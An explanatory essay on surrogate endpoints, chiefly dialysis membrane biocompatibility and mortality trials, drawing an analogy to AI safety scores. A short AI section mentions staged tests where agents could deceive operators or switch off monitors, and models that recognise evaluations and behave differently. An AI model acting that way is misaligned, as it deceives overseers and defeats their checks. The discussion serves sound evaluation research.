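# Surrogate endpoints in dialysis membranes and in AI safety evaluation

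## Dialysis, surrogate endpoints and AI safety scores: the background

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of an outcome that matters in itself, because they expect it to predict that outcome. Dialysis membranes, the filters that clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed, are a well-documented case. Synthetic membranes provoke a weaker immune reaction than the older cellulose ones, and kidney doctors had reasons to hope that this would mean fewer deaths. But MacLeod, Campbell and colleagues reviewed 32 trials for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, and found no evidence that patients on synthetic membranes died less often (*Not enough evidence to show the effect of synthetic membranes*, 2005). AI developers also report measurements that stand in for harm in the world, such as the share of dangerous requests that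 a model refuses. It is an open question how far the harm falls when these measurements improve.

### How hemodialysis works

Hemodialysis does part of the kidneys' work outside the body. A pump sends the patient's blood through a dialyzer, a cartridge of up to 15,000 hollow fibers, and back into the patient (Chen, Ou and Lin, *Influence of Dialysis Membranes on Clinical Outcomes*, 2022). The blood flows inside the fibers and a salt solution called dialysate flows around them, so the fiber wall is the membrane. Waste such as urea is concentrated in the blood and diffuses through the wall into the dialysate, which contains none. Pressure also pushes surplus water through the wall, along with some dissolved waste. Blood cells and nearly all of the albumin, the main blood protein, are too large to pass. Patients usually have three sessions a week of about four hours each, so their blood meets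 a large foreign surface about 150 times a year.

*The Complement System in Dialysis* (Poppelaars, Faria and colleagues, 2018) defines biocompatibility as a material's capacity to touch the body without causing an inappropriate response. For dialysis membranes, the word mostly refers to how little the surface activates white blood cells and complement, a set of blood proteins that attack foreign surfaces.

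Dialysis membranes are made from three kinds of material. Unsubstituted cellulose, sold as Cuprophan, was cheap and allowed thin walls, but the many free hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) on its surface activate complement strongly. Manufacturers later made modified cellulose by replacing or masking these groups, most often with acetate. Synthetic membranes, which dominate the market today, consist of manufactured polymers such as polysulfone or polymethyl methacrylate. They still activate complement, but less than Cuprophan did.

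Flux is a different property that describes how much water the membrane lets through and how large a molecule can pass. Low-flux membranes remove urea well but remove little of the middle molecules, which are waste substances larger than urea. Of these, researchers usually measure beta-2 microglobulin, a small protein that builds up over years of dialysis and can form deposits in the joints.

The boundary between low and high flux is less settled than the words suggest. In one classification that Chen and colleagues give, a high-flux dialyzer clears more than 20 milliliters of blood per minute of beta-2 microglobulin and a low-flux one clears less than 10. A Japanese registry study, *Effect of dialyzer membrane materials on survival in chronic hemodialysis patients*, puts the line at 15, and adds that under Japan's own scheme before 2016 everything from 10 upward counted as high-flux. A dialyzer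 that clears 12 milliliters a minute could therefore be low-flux, high-flux or neither, depending on whose table one uses. (The Japanese scheme fixes the blood flow at which laboratories measure clearance, so the scales may not line up exactly.)

Membrane material and flux are often correlated, and much of the evidence doesn't separate their effects. Large pores are hard to make in natural cellulose, whereas makers of synthetic membranes can adjust pore size through the preparation temperature and additives. Polysulfone, a synthetic, comes in both low-flux and high-flux versions. A trial that compares Cuprophan with high-flux polysulfone therefore changes both material and flux. If fewer patients die on polysulfone, the cause could be its milder surface or its better removal of middle molecules. Comparing Cuprophan with low-flux polysulfone comes much closer to testing the material alone.

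MacLeod and colleagues found that beta-2 microglobulin fell only with high-flux membranes, which suggests that the pores caused the fall rather than the polymer. Palmer and colleagues later examined flux by itself in the Cochrane review *Does haemodialysis membrane type influence outcomes in people with kidney disease?* (2012). The review included 33 trials comparing high and low flux, too few to determine whether the effect of flux differed with the membrane's material or biocompatibility.

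### Surrogate endpoints and clinical endpoints

A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters directly to the patient. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) describes such outcomes in terms of how a person "feels, functions or survives". The US drug and device regulator (the FDA) publishes this glossary with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A surrogate endpoint is used to predict these outcomes instead of measuring them directly, and the glossary grades surrogates by the strength of the evidence for that prediction. A candidate surrogate is still under study, a "reasonably likely" one has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and a validated one has strong evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Biocompatibility never formally reached any of these grades as a surrogate for survival, because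 the FDA clears dialyzers without asking for survival data.

Surrogates are used for practical reasons. Trials that wait for deaths need many patients, long follow-up and a great deal of money. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) calls this a powerful incentive to look for something quicker. In chronic kidney disease, the outcomes that patients care about may take 10 to 20 years to occur, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025). Rare outcomes are also hard to study. One that affects one person in a thousand each year will occur about twice in a year-long trial of 2,000 people, which is too few events to compare two treatments. More than half of all drug approvals in the United States and Europe now rest on surrogates, according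 to reviews cited by Taylor and colleagues.

The standard warning about surrogate endpoints comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, run a higher risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so suppression seemed a reasonable surrogate for survival. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the investigators first tried patients on one of three drugs. They then randomly assigned to drug or placebo only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruited by March 1989, so the surrogate had already improved in every patient who went on to take a drug. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), after ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators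 stopped that part of the trial.

The relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. In CAST, 7.7 percent of patients died on the drugs and 3.0 percent on placebo, so the relative risk was 2.5; a value of 1 would have meant no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval is a range that reflects the uncertainty in that estimate due to chance. If investigators repeated the trial many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. For deaths in CAST, the interval ran from 1.6 to 4.5, and because even the low end is well above 1, chance is a poor explanation of the extra deaths.

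An interval that includes 1 is easier to misread. In an invented example, 20 of 80 patients die on a new membrane and 25 of 80 on the old one. The relative risk is 0.8, with an interval from about 0.5 to 1.3. The trial has shown no benefit, but its data fit a membrane that halves the risk of death about as well as one that raises it by a third. 160 patients are far too few to support the claim that the membrane "does not reduce mortality". Many of the membrane trials were similarly small.

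### What a surrogate has to do

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the biostatistician Ross Prentice (1989) proposed that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if a test of whether two treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. He thought his colleagues used the word too loosely when they applied it to any measurement that correlated well with the true endpoint.

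He turned this definition into two conditions that researchers can check. Write T for the true endpoint (death, say), S for the patient's record on the surrogate so far, and Z for the treatment. Then

rate of T given S and Z = rate of T given S

rate of T given S ≠ rate of T

The first condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate record, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict their risk of death. The second is that the surrogate record does help us predict that risk. The first condition matters more because it means the surrogate captures the treatment's entire effect on survival.

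Some invented figures show how this works. Say that each year 20 in 100 patients with strong complement activation die, and 10 in 100 of those with weak activation, whichever membrane they use. Both conditions hold. If the old membrane leaves 80 percent of patients with strong activation and the new one only 20 percent, then 18 in 100 will die on the old membrane and 12 in 100 on the new. The better marker brings fewer deaths, as everyone hoped. Now let the new membrane also do some unrelated damage that adds 6 deaths per 100 patients at either level of activation. The marker improves exactly as before, and 18 in 100 die on both membranes. The first condition has failed, because two patients with the same activation now face different risks on different membranes. (Prentice also had to set aside the odd case in which a treatment shifts the surrogate in several ways whose effects on the average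 risk cancel out.)

A measurement is therefore a surrogate only for particular treatments. Prentice gives the example of trials in which the true endpoint is coronary heart disease. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate when the trial compares drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one when the trial compares drugs that lower cholesterol.

It is also hard to design an endpoint that meets the first condition. Prentice considered breast cancer screening trials in which researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be wide enough that the cancers outside it hardly ever kill, and narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, screening makes no difference to her chance of dying from it.

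A checklist for trial reports, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024), calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". To check the first condition, researchers need the data on the true endpoint that they hoped to do without. They then have to show that no difference remains between the treatments, but a small trial will often find none simply because it is small.

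### How surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets (1996) note in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate may not be on the causal path from disease to death. The disease then causes both the marker and the deaths, so the two are correlated in patients. A treatment that lowers the marker does not reduce deaths, just as aspirin lowers a fever without treating the infection. Complement activation would be such a marker if it merely accompanied whatever kills people on dialysis.

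A surrogate may also lie on only one of several paths to the outcome. People on dialysis die of heart disease, infections and many other causes. Even a membrane that did not activate complement at all could prevent only the deaths that complement activation helps to cause. If those are a small share of the total, a trial of a few hundred patients would probably miss the gain.

The treatment may also act by a route that the surrogate does not measure, which can hide a benefit or a harm. A high-flux membrane might help patients by clearing middle molecules, and measuring complement would not reveal this. CAST appears to be a case of hidden harm. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but killed patients by a mechanism that the investigators could not establish.

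In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Liu, Jiang and colleagues note in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) that this can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are well correlated. One difficulty is that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. A trial can therefore show that the surrogate and survival both improved on average without showing whether the patients whose surrogate improved were the ones who lived longer.

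### Evidence within a trial and across trials

Researchers therefore look for evidence at two levels. Individual-level surrogacy means that people in a trial who do better on the surrogate also do better on the outcome. Prentice's stricter form also requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's effect on the outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that, across many trials, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Taylor and colleagues report that the agencies that decide whether health systems should pay for a treatment give the most weight to trial-level evidence. This is because these agencies have to predict a treatment's effect rather than an individual patient's outcome.

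The second kind of evidence can be weak even where a link looks obvious, such as the link between shrinking tumors and prolonging life. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that the effect of chemotherapy or targeted drugs on tumor response usually predicts their effect on survival only weakly or moderately.

Kidney medicine does have a reliable surrogate, the slope of the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). GFR measures how much blood the kidneys filter, and its slope shows how fast they are failing. In an analysis drawing on 66 randomized trials, Taylor and colleagues reported that a treatment's effect on the three-year slope accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in its effect on the clinical endpoint. This is impressive, but it is partly due to overlap between the surrogate and the endpoint, which included not only dialysis and transplantation but also a very low GFR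 and a doubling of creatinine, a blood measure of the same kidney function. The biology is also unusually favorable, because no one reaches kidney failure without a fall in GFR, whereas many people die without strong complement activation.

Trial-level evidence also does not automatically apply to new treatments. LDL cholesterol predicts cardiovascular deaths well in trials of statins, but apparently less well in trials of fibrates, another class of drugs that lower blood fats.

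### What an AI safety score is

An AI safety score is a figure that developers or outside testers compute from a model's behavior on a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts or tasks. The simplest is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests (such as for a nerve agent recipe) that the model declines. Careful testers also report how often it declines harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. The attack success rate is the share of disguised or reworded forbidden requests that the model complies with, so a lower rate is better. Many models now work as agents with access to files, email or code, and testers stage scenarios in which these models could gain from misconduct. For example, a model might be able to finish its task only by deceiving its operator or switching off a monitor. The score is the proportion of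 runs in which it does so.

Refusal and attack success rates are surrogates for the injuries and losses that people cause with a model's help. The misconduct rate is a surrogate for deception, theft or sabotage by agents working in real organizations. The reasons for using surrogates are the same as in medicine, but stronger. The worst harms are rare, they may be hard to trace to a particular model, and no one would propose comparing two models by waiting to see which contributes to more deaths.

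The parallel with membranes is an analogy that appears in neither literature and needs testing against cases. But Prentice's first condition translates readily. Let S be the score, T the harm, and Z whatever the developer did to the model, such as using a new training method or adding a filter. Under this condition, two models with the same score must cause harm at the same rate, regardless of how they achieved it. The failure routes translate too. The benchmark may consist of requests that no real attacker would make, it may cover one kind of misuse while most of the harm comes from another, or the training that raised the score may have changed the model in ways the benchmark does not measure.

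Even a sound score may not be proportional to the harm. If each attack has a 2 percent chance of success, independently of the others, someone who tries a hundred times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the rate to 1 percent halves the score but lowers that chance only to 63 percent.

Statisticians have already applied the theory of surrogates to AI, though to a different problem. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) treats a model's predictions as substitutes for data that are expensive to collect, for instance when a language model labels the tone of a text in place of a human reader. In safety testing, the model is in the position of the treatment instead of supplying the surrogate. The paper's method requires a subset of cases in which researchers have observed the true outcome, so that they can correct the predictions against it. Safety testers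 would also need such a subset.

A safety score is in one respect a less reliable surrogate than a blood test. Complement reacts to a membrane the same way whether or not a laboratory measures the reaction, but a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Developers can also train a model on prompts much like those in the benchmark.

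## Complement activation: the marker that improved and the injuries it missed

Within minutes of starting dialysis on a Cuprophan membrane, patients lose most of the neutrophils from their circulating blood. Neutrophils are the most common white blood cells and among the first to reach an infection. They return to the blood within an hour or two, usually before the session ends. Doctors described this fall in the late 1960s, and complement activation was later found to explain most of it. Because an ordinary blood count detects the fall, it became one of the standard measures of a membrane's biocompatibility.

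### From cellulose to the lungs

Complement activation can start in three ways. Antibodies set off the classical pathway, and certain sugars set off the lectin pathway. The alternative pathway needs neither, because a little of C3, the central complement protein, is always breaking down in the plasma. One of its fragments, C3b, attaches to nearby surfaces, and the hydroxyl groups on cellulose are good attachment points. Another protein, factor B, joins C3b to form an enzyme that cuts more C3, producing more C3b. Regulatory proteins quickly stop this loop on the body's own cells but are much less effective on plain cellulose.

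Each cut also releases a small fragment, C3a, into the plasma. Once enough C3b has built up, a second enzyme cuts the protein C5 and releases C5a, which attracts and activates neutrophils. The rest of C5 combines with four other proteins to form a complex. Laboratories now often measure the soluble form of this complex, sC5b-9.

In the early 1970s nobody knew that this was happening in dialyzers. Work on dogs suggested that the white cells were trapped in the lungs, not in the dialyzer as some researchers had supposed. Another group had infused people with plasma that had only touched the membrane, and their white cell counts fell too, so the cause had to be something in the plasma. Craddock, Fehr and colleagues (1977), in *Hemodialysis leukopenia*, set out to identify it.

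They first followed 34 consecutive patients on Cuprophan dialyzers. In every patient, neutrophils and monocytes, two types of white blood cell, fell steeply within 20 minutes. Lymphocytes fell by about a fifth and platelets hardly at all. This pattern suggested that complement was involved, because neutrophils and monocytes are the cells that respond to complement fragments. In eight patients the team also looked for activated C3. It appeared within ten minutes in the blood leaving the dialyzer and by 20 minutes in the blood entering it.

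Next they incubated human plasma with pieces of the membrane. The plasma's total complement activity fell by 25 percent, but C1, which starts the classical pathway, was unaffected. The membrane also activated C3 in plasma from a patient born without C2. Both the classical and the lectin pathways need C2, so the remaining explanation was the alternative pathway.

The rabbit experiments are the strongest evidence. The team incubated a rabbit's plasma with membrane, removed the membrane and infused the plasma back into the same animal. At the faster of two infusion rates, the neutrophil count fell by 96 percent. Blood samples from either side of the heart and lungs showed that about 85 percent of the neutrophils that entered did not come out, and microscopy showed that they filled the small vessels of the lungs. The neutrophil count recovered after the infusion stopped.

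Plasma heated enough to inactivate complement had no such effect, and neither did plasma from rabbits whose complement the team had used up with cobra venom. A chemical that blocks all the complement pathways prevented the fall, but one that blocks mainly the classical pathway did not. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all these results.

*Rapid activation of the complement system by cuprophane depends on complement component C4* (1998) later drew on two dialysis patients born without C4, a component the alternative pathway does not use. According to Poppelaars and colleagues, such patients still activate complement on the membrane, but less. Pathways other than the alternative one therefore also seem to contribute to the reaction, particularly to its speed.

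*Reversal of Hemodialysis Granulocytopenia and Pulmonary Leukostasis* (Skubitz and Craddock, 1981) found that white cell counts recovered during dialysis because neutrophils became less responsive to activated complement, not because the membrane gradually lost its power to activate it, as Craddock and colleagues had thought. Plasma leaving the dialyzer made neutrophils clump throughout the session, long after the patients' counts had recovered, and antibodies against C5 removed most of this activity. After two hours of dialysis, the patients' neutrophils had lost more than four-fifths of their clumping response to this plasma, though they reacted normally to a different stimulus. One patient with a severe viral infection already had very high levels of C5a before dialysis, and this patient's white count rose from 4,000 to 10,200 per microliter instead of falling. A normal count late in a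 session therefore doesn't mean that complement activation has stopped.

Neutrophils stuck in the lungs can also interfere with breathing. *Complement and leukocyte-mediated pulmonary dysfunction in hemodialysis* (1977) made this argument, and Skubitz and Craddock describe mismatched air and blood flow, and fluid in the lungs, in both animals and patients. This would explain why blood oxygen falls early in dialysis. But complement's link to the fall in oxygen is weaker than its link to the fall in white cells. A 1982 paper called the fall in white cells, the fall in oxygen and complement activation "three unrelated phenomena" in its title. Dialysate at the time contained acetate and removed carbon dioxide from the blood. Losing carbon dioxide makes people breathe less, so some of the fall in oxygen would have occurred with any membrane.

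### How much the newer membranes changed

Modifying the hydroxyl groups on cellulose weakens complement activation, as *Cellulose-ester as membrane materials for hemodialysis* (1994) reports. *On the Mechanisms of Haemodialysis-induced Neutropenia* (Heierli, Markert and colleagues, 1988) compared two cellulose membranes and three synthetic ones in the same 12 patients, one of whom died of a stroke after the first month. *Stimulation of neutrophil functions by C5adesArg* (Eckle, Kolb and colleagues, 1992) measured C5adesArg, the slightly shortened form into which plasma quickly converts C5a.

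| Membrane | Material | Neutrophils left at the lowest point (Heierli and colleagues) | Peak C5a, micrograms per liter (Eckle and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuprophan | Unsubstituted cellulose | 6% | 55 |
| Cellulose acetate | Modified cellulose | 49% | not tested |
| Hemophan | Modified cellulose | not tested | 8 |
| Polycarbonate | Synthetic | 45% | not tested |
| Polysulfone | Synthetic | 78% | 5 |
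| Polyacrylonitrile | Synthetic | 83% | not tested |

Neither study was a randomized trial. Heierli and colleagues tested the membranes in the same order in every patient, using dialyzers that differed in surface area. Eckle and colleagues used Cuprophan in only five sessions. Still, the gap between 6 and 78 percent is far too large for these flaws to explain, and nobody seriously disputes that polysulfone is milder than Cuprophan.

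The ranking of the membranes in between is less certain. *Biocompatibility of hemodialysis membranes*, a 2001 comparison, found that C3a and C5a were significantly higher with both Cuprophan and Hemophan than with another modified cellulose, whereas Eckle and colleagues had put Hemophan close to polysulfone.

The two standard measures, complement and white cells, also give conflicting results. In Heierli and colleagues' study, Cuprophan and cellulose acetate had produced similar amounts of a C3 fragment by the time neutrophil counts were lowest, yet Cuprophan removed 94 percent of the neutrophils and cellulose acetate 51 percent. Judged by complement alone, cellulose acetate looked no better than Cuprophan, the material it was meant to improve on. Eckle and colleagues note the reverse problem with Hemophan, which generates very little C5a but still lowers the white count.

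Blood tests also measure only the complement fragments that the membrane has not adsorbed. *Compartmental distribution of complement activation products in artificial kidneys* reports that polyacrylonitrile activated little complement in the laboratory but also rapidly adsorbed large amounts of the fragments C3a and C5a. This adsorption may be good for the patient, because fewer fragments return to the blood. But a low blood level can then occur either because the membrane activates little complement or because it adsorbs the fragments.

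Heierli and colleagues also achieved nearly as much improvement without changing the material. When they rinsed a Cuprophan dialyzer, stored it in formalin and used it again on the same patient, 66 percent of the neutrophils stayed in circulation instead of 6 percent. The likely reason is that proteins from the first session had coated the surface.

### Why researchers expected fewer deaths

Activated neutrophils could plausibly contribute to both heart disease and infection, two of the main causes of death on dialysis. Sacks, Moldow and Craddock showed in 1978 that neutrophils exposed to activated complement damage cultured cells from the lining of human blood vessels, mainly by releasing oxygen radicals. C5a also makes neutrophils produce tissue factor, which promotes clotting, and activated white cells release signaling proteins that spread inflammation. It was reasonable to think the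 damage would add up in the arteries over years of dialysis sessions.

But nobody had shown that it did. The evidence from patients is mostly correlations, several of which Poppelaars and colleagues collect. In one study, each additional 0.1 milligrams of C3 per milliliter of blood before a session was associated with a 20 percent higher rate of cardiovascular events (confidence interval 1 to 42 percent). In the same study, patients with intermediate levels of sC5b-9 did best, while both low and high levels were associated with more cardiovascular events and deaths. If sC5b-9 were simply a cause of death, the patients with the lowest levels should have done best. Perhaps their complement was already depleted, or perhaps both extremes are signs of some other illness. The samples were also taken before the session, so they provide little evidence about what the membrane did.

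Another weak point is enzyme release, one way neutrophils damage tissue. Craddock and colleagues found no rise in one such enzyme, lysozyme, in patients or rabbits while the neutrophils were stuck in the lungs. Neutrophils release another enzyme, elastase, during dialysis, but Eckle and colleagues could not trigger this by exposing the cells to plasma rich in C5a. They concluded that contact with the membrane must also contribute. If so, a membrane that lowers C5a could still cause some of the harm.

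Exhausted neutrophils may leave dialysis patients more vulnerable to infection. Skubitz and Craddock found that after two hours on Cuprophan, patients' neutrophils moved toward C5a about two-thirds less than before. Cells that can't follow this signal should be worse at finding bacteria, though the same cells still responded normally to a compound that mimics a bacterial signal. Nakayama, Miyakawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Role of Neutrophil-Driven Amplification of Chronic Microinflammation*, still describe it as unclear whether the loss of healthy neutrophils during dialysis weakens a patient's defenses.

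Of the four injuries, malnutrition has the longest causal chain. Chronic inflammation suppresses appetite and breaks down muscle, and thin, inflamed dialysis patients with diseased arteries die early. Nakayama and colleagues suggest that dialysis amplifies inflammation that other illnesses have already started. This would make the membrane one contributor among several, and perhaps a small one in a patient with diabetes or an infected catheter.

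Researchers had good experimental evidence that cellulose activated complement and that complement activation made neutrophils collect in the lungs. The link from there to deaths years later was mostly inferred. That inference was sensible and well worth testing, but the benefit of reducing complement activation could shrink at each step.

### The activation that remains

Eckle and colleagues measured a peak C5a of 5 micrograms per liter even with polysulfone, about 25 times the upper limit they give for healthy adults. Poppelaars and colleagues report that plasma sC5b-9 rises by up to 70 percent during a session on modern membranes, and they think this is an underestimate because it leaves out whatever stays on the membrane.

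Polysulfone seems to trigger complement partly in a different way from cellulose. A blood protein called ficolin-2 sticks to polysulfone and starts the lectin pathway, and its plasma level falls by 41 percent in a single session. Polysulfone also adsorbs factor H, a protein that restrains the alternative pathway. Eliminating the hydroxyl groups therefore removed the main trigger in cellulose, but other triggers remained.

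Manufacturers are still trying to reduce the complement activation that remains. Ehlerding, Ries and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized investigation of increased dialyzer membrane hydrophilicity on hemocompatibility and performance*, tested FX CorAL, a polysulfone dialyzer that has more of a water-attracting polymer on its surface and is made by the German company Fresenius. Many of the paper's authors work for Fresenius. The trial enrolled 82 patients, who each used FX CorAL and two other polysulfone dialyzers for four weeks apiece, in random order. With all three, C3a peaked after 15 minutes and sC5b-9 after an hour. FX CorAL had the lowest peaks, though its advantage over the other Fresenius model for sC5b-9 could easily be due to chance.

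The trial showed a further improvement in the marker, but patients reported no difference in sleep, fatigue, itching or restless legs. Safety was similar, and the markers did not differ between sessions. The trial was far too short to measure any effect on survival.

*Comparison of the biocompatibility profiles of synthetic polysulfone and polyethersulfone dialysis membranes* (Belmouaz, Cogne and colleagues, 2026) found even less room for improvement. In 36 patients on three synthetic membranes, neutrophils had fallen by a median of 1 to 9 percent after 15 minutes, and median C3a had also fallen. The comparison was small and not randomized, and its C3a result conflicts with the peak that Ehlerding and colleagues saw at the same point. Laboratory figures also vary widely. *In Vitro Thrombogenicity Evaluation of Hemodialyzers* (February 2026) circulated blood through current dialyzers and measured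 sC5b-9 increases of 1,008 to 6,585 micrograms per liter per hour.

*The Janus-faced nature of complement in hemodialysis* (Canaud, Stenvinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as well recognized that repeated low-grade activation is associated with higher mortality, particularly from heart disease. The objections to the earlier correlations apply here too, so this association does not establish that the remaining activation causes deaths.

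*Increased Cardiovascular Mortality in Hemodialysis* (Pethő, Fülöp and colleagues, 2025) compares hemodialysis with peritoneal dialysis, in which the patient's own abdominal lining filters the blood, so the blood never touches an artificial membrane. Pethő and colleagues argue that hemodialysis patients have more cardiovascular deaths in the first years, and they propose immune activation as a possible reason. But patients and their doctors choose between the two treatments, and healthier patients may choose peritoneal dialysis more often, which could also explain the difference. Poppelaars and colleagues see no major difference in mortality between the two groups. Pethő and colleagues also note that the gap disappears after a few years and that patients with coronary artery disease did worse on peritoneal dialysis.

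Severe reactions to complement activation still happen, though rarely. *Complement-mediated dialysis reaction during regular hemodialysis treatment* (Pethő, Schnabel and Dézsi, 2024) describes a 52-year-old man who had been on dialysis for three years when he had such a reaction toward the end of a session.

### AN69 and bradykinin

Some patients on AN69 went into shock soon after their blood reached the dialyzer, even though AN69 was one of the best membranes available by the usual measures. It is a polyacrylonitrile membrane, a type that adsorbs C3a and C5a and that kept the most neutrophils in circulation in Heierli and colleagues' comparison.

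The cause was the membrane's strong negative charge. Blood contains a set of proteins, separate from complement, that reacts to negatively charged surfaces and releases bradykinin, a small molecule that widens blood vessels. Normally this does little harm because enzymes destroy bradykinin quickly. One of the most important is angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE), which is blocked by ACE inhibitors, common drugs for high blood pressure and heart failure. In a patient taking one of these drugs, bradykinin can build up quickly, widening the vessels and making blood pressure collapse.

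In 1990, Belgian doctors reported that the patients who had these reactions on AN69 were taking ACE inhibitors. The FDA issued a safety alert in 1992, and ACE inhibitor labels still carry a warning. Doctors could avoid the danger by changing either the drug or the membrane. The manufacturer later released a version of AN69 with a coating that covers much of the negative charge.

A study of complement could not have predicted these reactions, because two patients could have the same low C3a on the same membrane and only the one taking an ACE inhibitor would be in danger. A small trial would probably have missed them too. Pethő, Fülöp and colleagues put the rate of severe hypersensitivity reactions from all causes at about 4 in 100,000 cases of hemodialysis. If a case means a session, a trial the size of Ehlerding and colleagues' would average about 0.1 reactions. The rate was certainly higher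 among patients who combined AN69 with an ACE inhibitor, but to find that out, someone had to think of looking at that group.

AN69's reputation for activating little complement may also depend on which fragment researchers measure. In the 2026 laboratory comparison, sC5b-9 rose fastest with Nephral, a dialyzer that uses the coated version of AN69, though results from a laboratory circuit may not hold in patients. The membrane may adsorb the small fragments and leave the much larger sC5b-9 in the blood. Nakayama and colleagues still list AN69 among the advanced materials that could improve biocompatibility.

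### The Althane deaths

In 2001, patients in several countries died suddenly during dialysis or within hours of it. They had used Althane dialyzers, made by the American medical company Baxter. Authorities linked more than 50 deaths to these dialyzers, 23 of them in Croatia, and Spain had another large cluster. Dialysis patients often die suddenly of heart disease, so a single death would have attracted little attention. The clusters of deaths in clinics that used the same product revealed the problem.

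Baxter's investigation led to a plant in Sweden where workers used a perfluorocarbon, a dense and chemically inert liquid, to find leaks in dialyzers that needed repair. They were supposed to remove all of it afterward, but some dialyzers left the plant with liquid still inside. *Hemoincompatibility in Hemodialysis-Related Therapies and Their Health Economic Perspectives* (Hornig, Bowry et al., 2024) describes the result as gas embolism: the liquid entered the bloodstream and formed bubbles, which can block the small vessels of the lungs and stop the circulation.

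Even careful testing of the membrane material for complement activation would not have caught the fault in Baxter's Althane dialyzers, which was liquid left in units that had been repaired. A repaired dialyzer could be lethal even though its fibers were identical to those of a safe one from the same line. Laboratories would have had to test the repaired units for leftover liquid. Baxter withdrew the dialyzers in October 2001 and then stopped making them.

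## Acute kidney failure: the trials that compared membranes and counted deaths

Acute kidney failure offers the most direct test of whether membrane material affects survival. The kidneys stop working within hours or days, often because of major surgery, shock or a severe infection, and many patients who survive recover enough function to stop dialysis. So many die that even a short trial can record a useful number of deaths. *A multicenter comparison of dialysis membranes* (Himmelfarb, Tolkoff Rubin and colleagues, 1998) reports mortality of close to 60 percent in several large studies.

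Doctors also had a reason to suspect Cuprophan in acute kidney failure. Neutrophils activated by the membrane could reach the already injured kidney, injure it further and delay its recovery. The early trials therefore measured mainly recovery, with death as a secondary outcome, as Helmut Schiffl, who ran one of them, pointed out in a 2001 letter, *The Role of Dialyzer Biocompatibility in Acute Renal Failure*.

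### The trials that favored synthetic membranes

Hakim, Wingard and Parker (1994), in *Effect of the dialysis membrane in the treatment of patients with acute renal failure*, assigned 72 patients to dialysis with a Cuprophan membrane or a synthetic polymethyl methacrylate (PMMA) membrane. The two groups were similar in age, urine output and severity of illness when dialysis began. On PMMA, 23 of 37 patients recovered kidney function, compared with 13 of 35 on Cuprophan. The median number of sessions before recovery was 5 on PMMA, compared with 17 on Cuprophan. Survival was 57 percent on PMMA and 37 percent on Cuprophan.

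With so few patients, the 20-point gap in survival had a P value of 0.11. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this big if the membranes were equally good, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when it is below 0.05. Hakim and colleagues therefore claimed only better recovery in their conclusion. Recovery was also an imperfect guide to survival. On PMMA, 23 patients recovered kidney function but only 21 survived, so at least two recovered and still died.

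The survival difference was largest among the 40 patients, 20 in each group, who were still passing a fair amount of urine when they started dialysis. Of these, 80 percent survived on PMMA and 40 percent on Cuprophan (P = 0.01). Subtracting them from the totals leaves the patients who passed little urine, of whom 5 of 17 survived on PMMA and 5 of 15 on Cuprophan. The whole survival advantage therefore came from the first subgroup, where it amounted to eight people. The reason could reasonably be that a kidney that still makes urine has more function left to lose. But if one looks at enough subgroups in a small trial, chance can easily produce a difference of eight survivors in one of them.

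Himmelfarb and colleagues, including all three researchers from the 1994 trial, then studied 153 patients at several hospitals. They used only low-flux membranes, so pore size could not explain a difference. Survival was 57 percent on the synthetic membranes and 46 percent on cellulose, and recovery was 64 percent against 43 percent. The abstract labels both recovery figures as cellulose, but the 64 percent must belong to the synthetic group, because the paper concludes that the milder membranes did better. The differences were again largest in patients who were still passing urine when dialysis began. Among these patients, 70 percent of those on cellulose fell below 400 milliliters of urine a day after starting dialysis, compared with 44 percent of those on synthetic membranes. This fits the idea that the membrane was injuring the kidney, and makes the 1994 subgroup result harder to dismiss.

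Himmelfarb and colleagues assigned the two membranes alternately instead of at random, which weakens the trial. A doctor who knew what the last patient had received also knew what the next one would receive, and could, even unintentionally, hold back a very sick patient until the other membrane came up. The survival result also depends on a statistical adjustment. If the groups were of about equal size, a plain comparison of 57 and 46 percent gives a P value of about 0.17. The published value of 0.03 comes from a model that adjusts for APACHE II, a severity score that combines vital signs, blood tests, age and chronic illness. Adjusting for severity is legitimate and often makes a trial more sensitive, but a result that is significant only after adjustment deserves less confidence.

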